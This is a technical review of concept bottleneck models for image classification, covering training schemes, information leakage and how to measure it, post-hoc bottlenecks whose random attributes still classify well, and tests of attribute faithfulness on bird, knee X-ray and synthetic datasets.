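Developers can make the attribute rule part of the classifier instead of fitting an explanation to a finished network. In a concept bottleneck model, an estimator g computes attribute scores from the image, Â = g(x), and a class rule f computes the output from those scores, ŷ = f(Â). The rule therefore has perfect fidelity. If "black wing" has a weight of 2 for the class "crow", raising the black-wing score by one adds exactly 2 to the score for "crow".

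However, the weights describe only how the model combines its scores, and a score may not mean what its name suggests. A "black wing" score may be wrong. It may also correctly indicate a black wing but differ between black-winged species, which lets the class rule use it to identify the species. In ELUDE, annotators' labels reproduced only 29.4% of a bottleneck model's outputs, and both problems could have contributed.

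### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the independent scheme, the estimator learns to predict the attribute labels, and the class rule separately learns to predict the class from those labels. The rule receives estimates only after training. In the sequential scheme, the researchers train the estimator first, freeze it, and fit the class rule to its estimates. In the joint scheme, they train both stages together by minimising

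Σᵢ [ loss(yᵢ, f(g(xᵢ))) + λ Σⱼ loss(Aⱼ(xᵢ), gⱼ(xᵢ)) ].

The setting λ determines how much errors on the attributes count. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network that ignores the attributes, and as λ becomes very large, it approaches the sequential scheme.

The researchers also used 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded these from 0 to 4 for the severity of osteoarthritis, and the researchers merged the two lowest grades to make a scale from 0 to 3. The ten knee attributes included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the table, knee errors are root-mean-square errors, with each attribute scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and bird errors are shares of wrong answers. For the ordinary network, the attribute errors come from linear predictors that the researchers fitted to its features afterwards.

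| Training scheme | Knee grade | Knee attributes | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, the joint scheme lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and the other two lowered it by 6 to 7. The bird errors come from the estimated attributes, since the labels are enough to identify the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) trained a class rule directly on the bird labels, and the rule named every species correctly.

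The independent scheme fits the rule to human labels but applies it to the estimator's predictions, so the fitting takes no account of how often the estimator gets each attribute wrong. Suppose bill shape always distinguishes two species and wing colour does so 90% of the time, but the estimator gets bill shape right in only 70% of photographs and wing colour in 95%. A rule fitted to labels relies on bill shape and is right 70% of the time. A rule fitted to estimates relies on wing colour instead. If the errors are independent, it is right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of photographs.

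The mismatch had little effect in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The independent and sequential schemes differed by 0.3 points on the bird data and by no more than the variation between training runs on the knee data.

The researchers also tested whether a bottleneck protects a model from misleading backgrounds. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds during training, which makes the background a less useful clue to it. The attribute error was still about 7%, roughly twice the error on the original photographs. The estimator was probably still using the background to some extent, although the pasted images may also have been harder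 to read.

### Correcting an attribute by hand

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur can correct that attribute and run the class rule again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted attributes with the annotators' labels. Replacing two of the ten knee attributes reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. The two-species example shows why, because given the true attributes, the rule that relies on bill shape is always right, while the rule that relies on wing colour is right only 90% of the time.

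Changing the value of one attribute and watching the output directly tests what the output depends on, which a rule fitted from outside the network doesn't do. The test doesn't show what causes the disease. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling estimate would still improve the prediction.

If accuracy rises after a correction, the class rule is using the attribute roughly as the annotators meant it. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, so that attribute errors hardly counted, replacing its attribute estimates with the true values slightly increased its error. Its scores represented something other than the attributes they were named after. For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections also helped less with a linear class rule for knees than with a non-linear one, although the two had similar accuracy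 beforehand.

The bird corrections also improved accuracy, but the results are optimistic because each correction uses a label shared by the whole species, which gives the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by using these labels only for parts of the bird visible in the photograph. They also assumed that the person making the corrections makes no mistakes, but participants in the *Overlooked Factors* study did make them.

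### Information that the label does not carry

The scores in the joint knee model with low λ had drifted from their names, but leakage can occur even when the scores match the labels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = I(y; Â | A) = H(y | A) − H(y | Â, A).

H is the uncertainty about the class in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Leakage is therefore how much the estimates reduce the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known.

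Suppose two equally likely species both have black wings, so the label is 1 for every bird. The estimator gives 0.95 to birds of one species and 0.75 to birds of the other. Knowing the label leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimator predicts the wing label correctly for every bird. A class rule that splits the scores at 0.85 also identifies every bird's species correctly, although black wings cannot distinguish the two. If a user corrects a score of 0.75 to the true value of 1, the model switches to the wrong species.

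Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the leakage here, because both species then get a 1. Models that pass on rounded estimates have hard attributes, and models that pass on probabilities or unbounded scores have soft attributes. Rounding does not always remove all leakage. If the second species had a score of 0.45, it would round to 0 and still reveal the species. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by definition, but their hard models also have class rules trained on the attribute labels. Because these rules are not trained on the estimates, they cannot learn to use the estimator's errors.

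In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained models and questioned whether estimators use the right parts of an image. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues found it in sequential models, where the estimator is trained without the class. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes their test, in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only the attributes "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the images, so both labels were always 0 and gave no information about the answer. The model was still right about 69% of the time.

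In a repeat of that test, the same paper reports 67.3% with soft attributes and 50.5% with hard ones. With the 3s and 4s restored, hard attributes gave 59.6%, as one would expect if the model recognised those digits, a fifth of the total, and guessed the rest.

Leakage can arise even when the class has no influence on the estimator's training, because an estimator's score carries more information than a yes-or-no label. A simple estimator computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a probability. Images far from its decision boundary get scores closer to 0 or 1 than images near it, so the score partly reflects each image's distance from the boundary. If the classes tend to lie at different distances, the class rule can use the scores to separate them. In the paper's artificial dataset with useless attribute labels, which consists of four clusters, soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy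 and rounded scores gave 49.5%.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find which images are affected. They first train a tree to predict the class from the attribute labels. Each branch ends in a group of images that the tree can no longer divide. They try to divide each group further using soft estimates of the attributes already on that branch, with the same minimum group size. If this succeeds, the estimates must contain information that the labels lacked, and the reduction in uncertainty measures the leakage. In the black-wing example, the first tree would leave both species in one group, and a split at 0.85 would reduce the uncertainty by one bit. But because a tree chooses the best of many possible splits, small reductions can occur by chance and need checking on new images.

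The definition of leakage is uninformative for the standard bird dataset. Leakage cannot exceed H(y | A), the uncertainty about y that remains when all the attribute labels A are known, and this is zero for the full set of bird labels. By this definition, no bottleneck model leaks on that dataset, whatever information its scores contain. To detect leakage there, researchers have to examine attributes separately or remove some of them.

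Parisini and colleagues examine them separately. Their concepts-task leakage score for attribute k is

CTLₖ = max(0, [I(Âₖ; y) − I(Aₖ; y)] / H(y)),

which is the extra information about the class in the estimate as a share of the total uncertainty about the class. They average it over the attributes. A companion score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more the estimates reveal about one another than the labels do.

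The CTL score can miss leakage when an estimate has also lost information. For a single attribute,

I(y; Âₖ | Aₖ) = I(Âₖ; y) − I(Aₖ; y) + I(y; Aₖ | Âₖ).

The last term is the information about the class that is in the label but missing from the estimate. If an estimator is often wrong about black wings but its estimates reveal the species in some other way, the gain and the loss can cancel, giving a CTL score of zero.

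The researchers tested their scores by comparing them with the accuracy a model loses when labels replace all its attribute estimates. They measured this loss relative to a class rule trained on labels. The loss can be large even when a model's attribute and task accuracies are both 100%, as they were for two models trained on artificial images of 3D shapes. The model trained with λ at 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the one trained with λ at 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

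Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 for the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 for birds. Correlations for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for hard models. CTL is the better measure, but a correlation of 0.49 means it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the loss.

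Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to study what increases leakage. Weak training on the attributes increased it, but raising λ never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often made the class harder to learn. Unbounded attribute scores leaked more than probabilities. Removing attributes increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear class rule for a non-linear relationship increased it in 7 of 9.

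A third measure compares estimates with labels in a prediction task. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the attributes by how strongly their labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the labels of the first ℓ attributes and another on the estimates, and compare their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Repeating this for every ℓ gives

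LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(0, F1 from estimates − F1 from labels) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1 from labels).

The score measures what share of the possible improvement over the labels the estimates achieve. The researchers applied it to a standard bottleneck model and to models that learned their attributes from vision-language models (which match images with text) instead of from annotators. The tasks were finding a particular object in rendered scenes, predicting the recorded gender of celebrities, and identifying birds. Each cell shows the F1 score for the class, then LEAK.

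| Model | Rendered scenes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.02 |

A low LEAK score is not necessarily a good sign. VLG-CBM has the lowest score on the rendered scenes, but its class predictions there were almost random, so its estimates had little information to leak. The low scores on birds partly reflect the labels, which identify the species so well that the estimates can seldom do better.

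The results on faces are harder to dismiss, because the three models without human labels matched or exceeded the standard model's F1 and leaked at least as much. Debole and colleagues used fairly small vision-language models to keep costs down, and larger ones may supply better attributes. Better attributes alone would not remove the leakage, because the standard model also leaked with human labels.

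### The cost of hard attributes and side channels

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each predicted attribute to 0 or 1 and train the class rule on human-labelled attributes, but this also discards legitimate uncertainty. A score of 0.5 for a wing attribute may mean that the wing is in shadow, and if one species usually sits in the shade, that uncertainty helps identify it.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* proposes a compromise called Monte-Carlo dropout. This method runs the estimator many times with random neurons switched off, rounds each result to 0 or 1, and averages the rounded results. A clearly black wing gets a 1 almost every time, so its average no longer shows whether the original score was 0.95 or 0.75. A doubtful wing still gets a value between 0 and 1.

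On the four clusters, this method reduced class accuracy to 49.7%, as it should when the attribute is useless. On another artificial dataset, where one class consisted of images with an ambiguous attribute, it reached 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary rounding. By the definition above, this result still depends on leakage, because the labels in that dataset do not help to predict the class. The paper in effect treats uncertainty about an attribute as acceptable information. On the handwritten digits, the method did no better than rounding.

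Hard attributes reduce accuracy most when the list is incomplete, because even perfect estimates can predict the class no better than the labels do. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the attributes, the accuracy of a class rule trained on the remaining labels fell from 100% to 83.6% for birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% for skin lesions.

A side channel can recover some of this accuracy by passing unnamed features directly from the image to the class rule, much as ELUDE adds unnamed features to its labels. Koh and colleagues point out that users can then no longer cleanly correct a single attribute. If the side channel also detects beds, setting "bed" to zero may leave the output at "bedroom". In the worst case, the class rule ignores the attributes, and the model is an ordinary network that also predicts attributes.

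Concept embedding models add capacity within the attributes. For each attribute, the model computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and passes on a mixture weighted by the estimated probability that the attribute is present. The vectors differ from image to image and can carry information about much more than that one attribute. According to Parisini and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of the attributes could not have been necessary for it.

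These models often respond well to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues found a possible reason that has little to do with the attribute's meaning. Developers usually make random corrections during training, each of which selects the vector that matches the true label. The model can therefore learn to put more information about the class into that vector than into the other one. The researchers found this "alignment leakage" on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on the other three they tested.

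### The case for leakage

Most work on the subject treats leakage as a defect. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar and colleagues point out that accurate attribute estimates do not guarantee a bottleneck, because the scores can carry other information too. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that scores leak but argues that trying to prevent it is a mistake.

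He argues that attribute lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and developers seldom know in advance every attribute a task will need. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal attributes, the remaining labels may not identify reptiles. The image contains information about the class that the labels lack, I(y; x | A), and a model without leakage cannot use it. Since users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy, he concludes that developers should control leakage instead of removing it.

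He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each attribute's representation must consist of a part C̄ₖ that a correction replaces and a remainder Rₖ that it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders together to hold all the information about the class that the labels lack:

I(y; R | A) ≈ I(y; x | A).

The second, localisation, requires the replaceable part to add as much information about the class as the true attribute adds to the other attributes:

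I(y; C̄ₖ | Rₖ, Â₋ₖ) ≈ I(y; Aₖ | A₋ₖ),

where the subscript −k means all attributes except k. The black-wing scores of 0.95 and 0.75 are not benign, because a correction overwrites the number that identifies the species. If that information were in a separate number, a user could set the wing to 1 without losing it.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to training that measures the class loss after the true labels have replaced all the attribute estimates. With an ideal class rule, the smallest possible value of this loss is

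H(y | A, R) = H(y | A) − I(y; R | A).

The data fix H(y | A), so reducing the loss means increasing the information in R. The proof assumes that corrections are localised. He hypothesises that this happens because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading an attribute from the place where the correct value appears is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

The main experiment used 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, or 22 attributes in all. A model with 500 unnamed features and the extra loss term reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the baseline, an independently trained model with soft scores and no unnamed features. Both estimated the attributes about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The larger model also responded to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the baseline with every attribute corrected. The unnamed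 features therefore supplied information that the 22 attributes lacked.

Without the extra term, the same kind of model and some other leaky designs hardly responded to corrections. Adding the term made them respond, and Espinosa Zarlenga reports the same trend on four other sets of images and attributes. One design, which stored the leaked information in the attribute scores themselves, was an exception. With only 9 of 85 animal attributes, it was more accurate than the baseline before corrections, but its accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the scores.

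These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They are weaker evidence that the model uses attributes as a person would. In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained it with the extra loss term, but never trained the neurons to match the attributes. The network still learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons' average AUC for the attributes was 80.8%. He takes this as a sign of localisation. The test also shows that a model can learn to use the labels a person inserts even when its own estimates are only loosely related to them.

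The extra loss does not guarantee that the class rule will use the attributes either. If the unnamed features identify the class perfectly, the rule can ignore the attributes and still reach the lowest possible loss. A similar problem was possible on a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, because the model could use the unnamed features to memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed features during training to make the class rule rely more on the attributes.

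To compare how the models use attributes, he looked at the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the baseline, while two baselines from different training runs shared 4.45. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.01. The leaky model gives its largest weights to mostly the same attributes as the baseline. But 500 small weights can together affect a score more than five large ones, and a weight's influence also depends on how much its feature varies. A better test would measure how much of the variation in each class score comes from the unnamed features.

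Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about incomplete lists. If even a flexible classifier cannot predict the class from the attribute labels, and no further labels are available, they advise against using attributes for the task. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from attributes of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those attributes do not record. If the model encodes the spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for the wrong reason. Benign leakage would keep information about the spread separate from the grade, but the doctor still could not see what the model had inferred about the spread.

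Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining the model with explaining the truth. In a hard bottleneck without a side channel, every output follows from the listed attributes, so the list explains the output completely even when the output is wrong. The missing attributes reduce the model's accuracy but not the explanation's fidelity. In the leaky model, two birds with identical attribute scores can get different outputs, and the list does not explain why.

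## Why task accuracy does not show that the attributes are right

Koh and colleagues could train their bottleneck models because every training image had attribute labels. Most developers have no such labels for their own task. A post-hoc bottleneck reduces the labelling work by building on a trained network. The developer freezes the network up to its features and adds two small layers. The first, an attribute layer, turns the features into attribute scores, and the second, a class rule, turns those scores into a class.

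The attribute layer still needs labels to learn from. Developers usually either train it on another dataset that already has labels, such as Broden, or use a vision-language model to label their own images. CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, scores how well an image fits a phrase such as "yellow belly". Grounding DINO, an object detector, draws boxes around whatever fits the phrase, and the developer marks the attribute as present if a box's confidence score is high enough.

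Developers who have no human labels for their own images can't measure attribute accuracy, so they tend to report task accuracy instead. This leaves them unable to check for inaccurate attributes, which are a real risk. The attributes that Koh and colleagues estimated linearly from an ordinary network's features were less accurate than those their bottleneck models predicted.

### Random directions that classify well

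Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why a post-hoc bottleneck can be accurate even if its attributes mean nothing. Suppose a network's features vary in only two ways, z₁ and z₂, and the score for some class is 3z₁ − z₂. A developer picks two directions at random and names their scores "striped" and "red":

striped = z₁ + z₂,
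red = z₁ − 2z₂.

Neither score is related to stripes or colour. But the two equations can be solved for z₁ and z₂, which gives a class score of (5/3) × striped + (4/3) × red. A linear class rule with these weights reproduces the network's score for every image, so a reader would conclude that the class depends on stripes and redness.

The general construction assumes that the features lie in a flat subspace and has four steps.

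1. The feature vector a has d entries but varies in only m ways. It can therefore be written as a = Uz, where U is fixed and z holds m numbers that differ from image to image.
2. The attribute layer multiplies the features by K random directions, the rows of a matrix P. The attribute scores are Â = Pa = (PU)z.
3. If K is at least m, random directions almost certainly provide enough independent equations to recover z. The solution is z = (PU)⁺Â, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.
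4. The original features are then a = U(PU)⁺Â. If the network's final layer has weights W, its class scores are WU(PU)⁺Â.

The product WU(PU)⁺ is a fixed matrix, so a linear class rule can use it as its weights. Real features probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that random directions still roughly preserve the distances between images in that case. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d. But recovering the features may then take a more flexible class rule than a linear one.

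They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using features from a CLIP image network. They filled the attribute layer with random numbers, scaled each direction to length 1, and trained only a linear classifier, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. As they added directions, the accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the features with less error. Bottlenecks with real attributes, taken from Broden, from a database of general knowledge or from a language model's suggestions, were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. The results were similar on three other datasets, including the bird photographs.

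The real attributes may still have been meaningful, but task accuracy could not distinguish them from random ones. Accuracy is more informative when there are fewer attributes than features (K below m), because the scores must then lose some of the features. Limiting each class to a few attributes should also help, since the construction generally gives weight to every random direction.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) selects the attributes that best reconstruct an image network's features, and reports higher accuracy than with random or cluster-based selection. Accuracy improved little beyond 300 attributes, and the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. These results also fit the explanation that the attributes mainly serve as coordinates for the features.

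Bottlenecks in actual use show the same gap between the two kinds of accuracy. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested Label-free CBM, which learns its attributes from CLIP's scores. On rendered scenes of 3D shapes, its F1 score was 0.96 for the class and 0.57 for the attributes. The attribute score averages the F1 for "present" and "absent", so marking every attribute absent would score roughly 0.46. On celebrity faces, the class and attribute scores were 0.99 and 0.58.

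The birds are a more extreme case. Label-free CBM reached a class F1 of 0.67, but its average attribute AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than ranking the photographs at random. VLG-CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's boxes, had an attribute AUC of 0.91 but a lower class F1 of 0.60. A developer who chose between them by task accuracy would have picked the model with the worse attributes.

### Replacing the learned class rule with the correct one

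A learned class rule can adapt to scores with the wrong meaning. If the "red" score is high for striped objects, the rule uses it to detect stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the learned rule with the correct one, which maps the true attributes to classes. The correct rule treats a high "red" score as evidence of red, so it fails if the score measures something else.

This oracle test requires a task whose correct rule is known. In the synthetic dataset Elements, every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so one class might be "red striped square". The researchers trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and built bottlenecks to classify single-object images into 36 classes, where random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

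Some attribute layers learned from correct labels but on different kinds of image: single objects from the task, groups of objects that all had the attribute, groups in which at least one object had it, and visually dissimilar images such as abstract patterns. Other layers learned from the task's own images but with imperfect labels. The table shows attribute accuracy on the task's images, measured against the true attributes.

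| Source of the attributes | Attribute accuracy | Task accuracy, learned rule | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Groups, all objects have the attribute | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Groups, at least one object has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Dissimilar images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
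| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every bottleneck has almost perfect accuracy with the learned rule, but with the correct rule accuracy falls to 21% for attributes learned on dissimilar images and to 4%, barely above chance, for those learned from Grounding DINO's labels.

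Higher attribute accuracy did not mean a better oracle result. Grounding DINO's labels gave 85% attribute accuracy and the worst oracle result, while groups of objects with a shared attribute gave 70% accuracy and an almost perfect oracle result. This is partly because most attributes are absent from any given object. If the 36 classes combined three shapes, three colours and four textures, each object would have three of ten attributes. An estimator that marked all ten absent would be right 70% of the time, but the class rule could not use its output to tell the classes apart.

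The two measures also use the scores differently. Attribute accuracy depends on a cut-off between "present" and "absent", whereas a class rule can compare scores. Suppose the scores for red, blue and green are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three colours count as absent, but a rule that picks the highest score still chooses red. This could explain the 70% and 99% for the groups with a shared attribute. For the same reason, the oracle test can give a low result because the scores are on the wrong scale. If "striped" scores run from 0 to 10 and "red" scores from 0 to 1, a correct rule that adds them up will give texture too much weight, even if both scores rank the images perfectly. Some of the fall to 4% may be due to scale, and rescaling each attribute's scores before the test would show how much.

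Schmalwasser and colleagues call an attribute layer faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true attributes. Under the definitions used here, this criterion is closer to attribute accuracy than to faithfulness. Even perfectly accurate attributes would not show how the learned class rule uses them, since the rule can also exploit leakage.

### Attributes learned on different images

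The first cause of failure that Schmalwasser and colleagues identify is dataset shift. The attribute layer trained on dissimilar images was correct on 98% of those images but on only 77% of the task's images. "Striped" meant the same in both sets, but the network's features for a striped pattern differed from its features for a striped square. Changing the probe dataset also altered the rule for "corn field", but in Schmalwasser and colleagues' example the attribute estimates themselves are wrong.

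A bound from the theory of learning across datasets relates the two errors:

task error ≤ source error + ½d + remaining terms.

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are. The remaining terms account for the limited sample size and the error of the best single estimator for both sets, which the researchers assume is small. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell from the features which dataset an image came from. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction ε of images, d is about 2(1 − 2ε). This estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

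d is more useful for comparing datasets than for guaranteeing accuracy. When d is 2, the bound adds 1 to the source error and so permits any error. But the correlation between d and the loss of attribute accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of Elements datasets, and above 0.85 for a comparison of the bird photographs with Broden. Developers can also calculate d without attribute labels for their own images.

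The bird result is weaker than the correlation suggests, because two datasets allow only four pairings, and two of those pair a dataset with itself. The positive examples of each attribute also came from the source dataset and the negative ones from the target. An estimator could separate these by recognising the dataset instead of the attribute, and would then mark the attribute absent from every target image. This is more likely when the datasets are easier to tell apart, so the experiment's design may have produced part of the correlation.

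### Random and systematic label errors

Labelling the task's own images avoids dataset shift but introduces errors from the labeller. Only some patterns of error are harmful. For example, if 40 of 100 photographs show boats on water, 20 show water without a boat and 40 show neither, a vision-language model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water gets 80 labels right. An attribute layer trained on these labels learns to detect water, so it matches every label but wrongly marks "boat" on the 20 photographs of water without one. More photographs of the same kind, labelled the same way, would not correct this error.

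Now suppose the labeller identifies boats correctly, but a random 20% of its labels are then flipped. The labels are again 80% accurate, but with enough photographs they average 0.8 for boats and 0.2 for everything else. If the features distinguish boats from other things, the layer learns scores near these averages, and a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every photograph correctly. This is why flipping 25% of the Elements labels still left attribute accuracy at 98%.

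Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a general condition for harmless errors. Let Ã be the imperfect label, A the true one and fⱼ a feature. For a linear layer trained to the minimum of its loss on Ã, the average of (Â − Ã)fⱼ is zero for every feature, because otherwise a small change in the weights would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss against the true labels is then proportional to

E[(Â − A)fⱼ] = E[(Â − Ã)fⱼ] + E[(Ã − A)fⱼ] = E[(Ã − A)fⱼ].

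If the errors in the labels are unrelated to every feature, the layer trained on those labels is also the best layer for the true ones.

The derivation is sound, but randomly flipped labels do not satisfy the condition. A flip can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so if a share q of the labels is flipped, the average error is −q where the attribute is present and +q where it is absent. Any feature that helps to detect the attribute is therefore correlated with the error. With q at 25%, the best scores are 0.75 where the attribute is present and 0.25 where it is absent, instead of 1 and 0 for the true labels. Training on flipped labels still works because both scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, even though the layer is no longer optimal by the researchers' own definition.

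Random errors can do more damage when they all go in one direction. If a labeller misses 60% of boats at random and never marks one by mistake, the average label for a boat is 0.4, so no boat reaches a cut-off of 0.5. Boats still rank above everything else, so a lower cut-off would fix the result. Grounding DINO's errors on Elements included many misses. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had difficulty detecting most of the attributes.

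The researchers turn their condition into a score by averaging the absolute correlation between label errors and features, and a lower score should be better. Grounding DINO scored 0.142, CLIP 0.152 and DINOv3 0.155, so the researchers prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. In the oracle test, the order was reversed, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

The differences between the scores are small, and the score is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the errors. Size matters because the condition concerns the average product of error and feature, which depends on how large the errors are as well as how closely they follow the features. Schmalwasser and colleagues accept that both matter and measure the average error separately, but their ranking uses the correlation alone. Averaging over all features can also hide a strong correlation with the few that matter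 for an attribute.

The control for this score is puzzling too. With 40% of the labels flipped, the researchers found no more significant correlations than chance would produce. But for an attribute present in half of the images, the signed error would have a correlation of −√0.4, or about −0.63, with the attribute itself, so features that encode the attribute should also correlate with the error to some extent. Recording only whether a label was wrong, and not the direction of the error, would remove this correlation and could explain the result.

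Cosine similarity is no better at identifying good attribute layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared each learned direction with the one obtained from true labels on the task's images. The similarity was 0.02 both for the layer trained on flipped labels, which reached 98% in the oracle test, and for the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels, which reached 4%. For CLIP and DINOv3 it was 0.05. Redundant features may again be one reason, and the layer that reached 98% was also trained by a different method from the reference direction. Similarity was more informative among layers trained by the same method as the reference, falling from 0.97 for groups with a shared attribute to 0.47 for dissimilar images.

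Elements may also be unusually hard for vision-language models, which learn mostly from photographs. When Debole and colleagues compared such labels with human ones in earlier work, Grounding DINO had 18% precision and 64% recall on rendered 3D shapes, but 97% and 90% on birds. The 4% therefore shows how badly a bottleneck can fail even when its task accuracy is perfect, but it is a poor estimate of how Grounding DINO would perform on photographs.

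A small number of human labels can make the attributes much more accurate. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues estimate each of an image's attributes from the labelled images with the most similar network features. With 340 labelled images, or 0.71% of the training set, they raised the attribute F1 on rendered shapes from Label-free CBM's 0.57 to 0.91. On faces it rose only from 0.58 to 0.69, while a bottleneck trained on every human label reached 0.77. A developer with even a few hundred labels can also set some aside to measure attribute accuracy directly, which is more reliable than any of the indirect scores above.

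### Looking in the wrong part of the image

An accurate attribute estimate may come from the wrong evidence. For example, a model might give the correct tail colour because it recognises the bird's head. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing parts of the image. An attribute's local region is the smallest set of pixels needed to determine it, such as the tail for tail colour. Changes outside that region should not affect the estimate.

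In one test, researchers trained bottleneck models on drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently. All the models reached 100% attribute and task accuracy. The researchers then searched for the change outside an attribute's region that would most alter the model's estimate of that attribute. The estimates, which run from 0 to 1, moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more vulnerable even when the number of parameters stayed the same.

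This shows that altering pixels outside the region can change the estimates, but not that the estimates normally depend on those pixels. The search could produce pixel patterns that never occur in real drawings, and image networks are often sensitive to such patterns.

Masking is a milder test. Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around one body part in the bird photographs and measured how much the estimates of that part's attributes changed. They compared this with the change when they covered an unrelated part instead. They did the same with everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, whose attributes are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table gives the average change in the estimate.

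| Model and images | Attribute's own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On birds, which part was covered made almost no difference. In one photograph, the model kept its estimate of tail colour after the tail was removed, and Raman and colleagues infer that it was using the body or head.

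The similarity between the columns is stronger evidence than the small size of the changes. The researchers read the figures as a loss of at most 15% in accuracy, but the figures measure changes in scores, not accuracy. Most attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering a brown tail, for example, should leave the estimate for "red tail" near zero. Even an ideal model would therefore have a low average in the first column, but its average in the second should be much lower, which is not true of these models. The researchers confirmed their results with patches of average colour, so the similarity is probably not just an effect of black patches disturbing the network wherever they appear.

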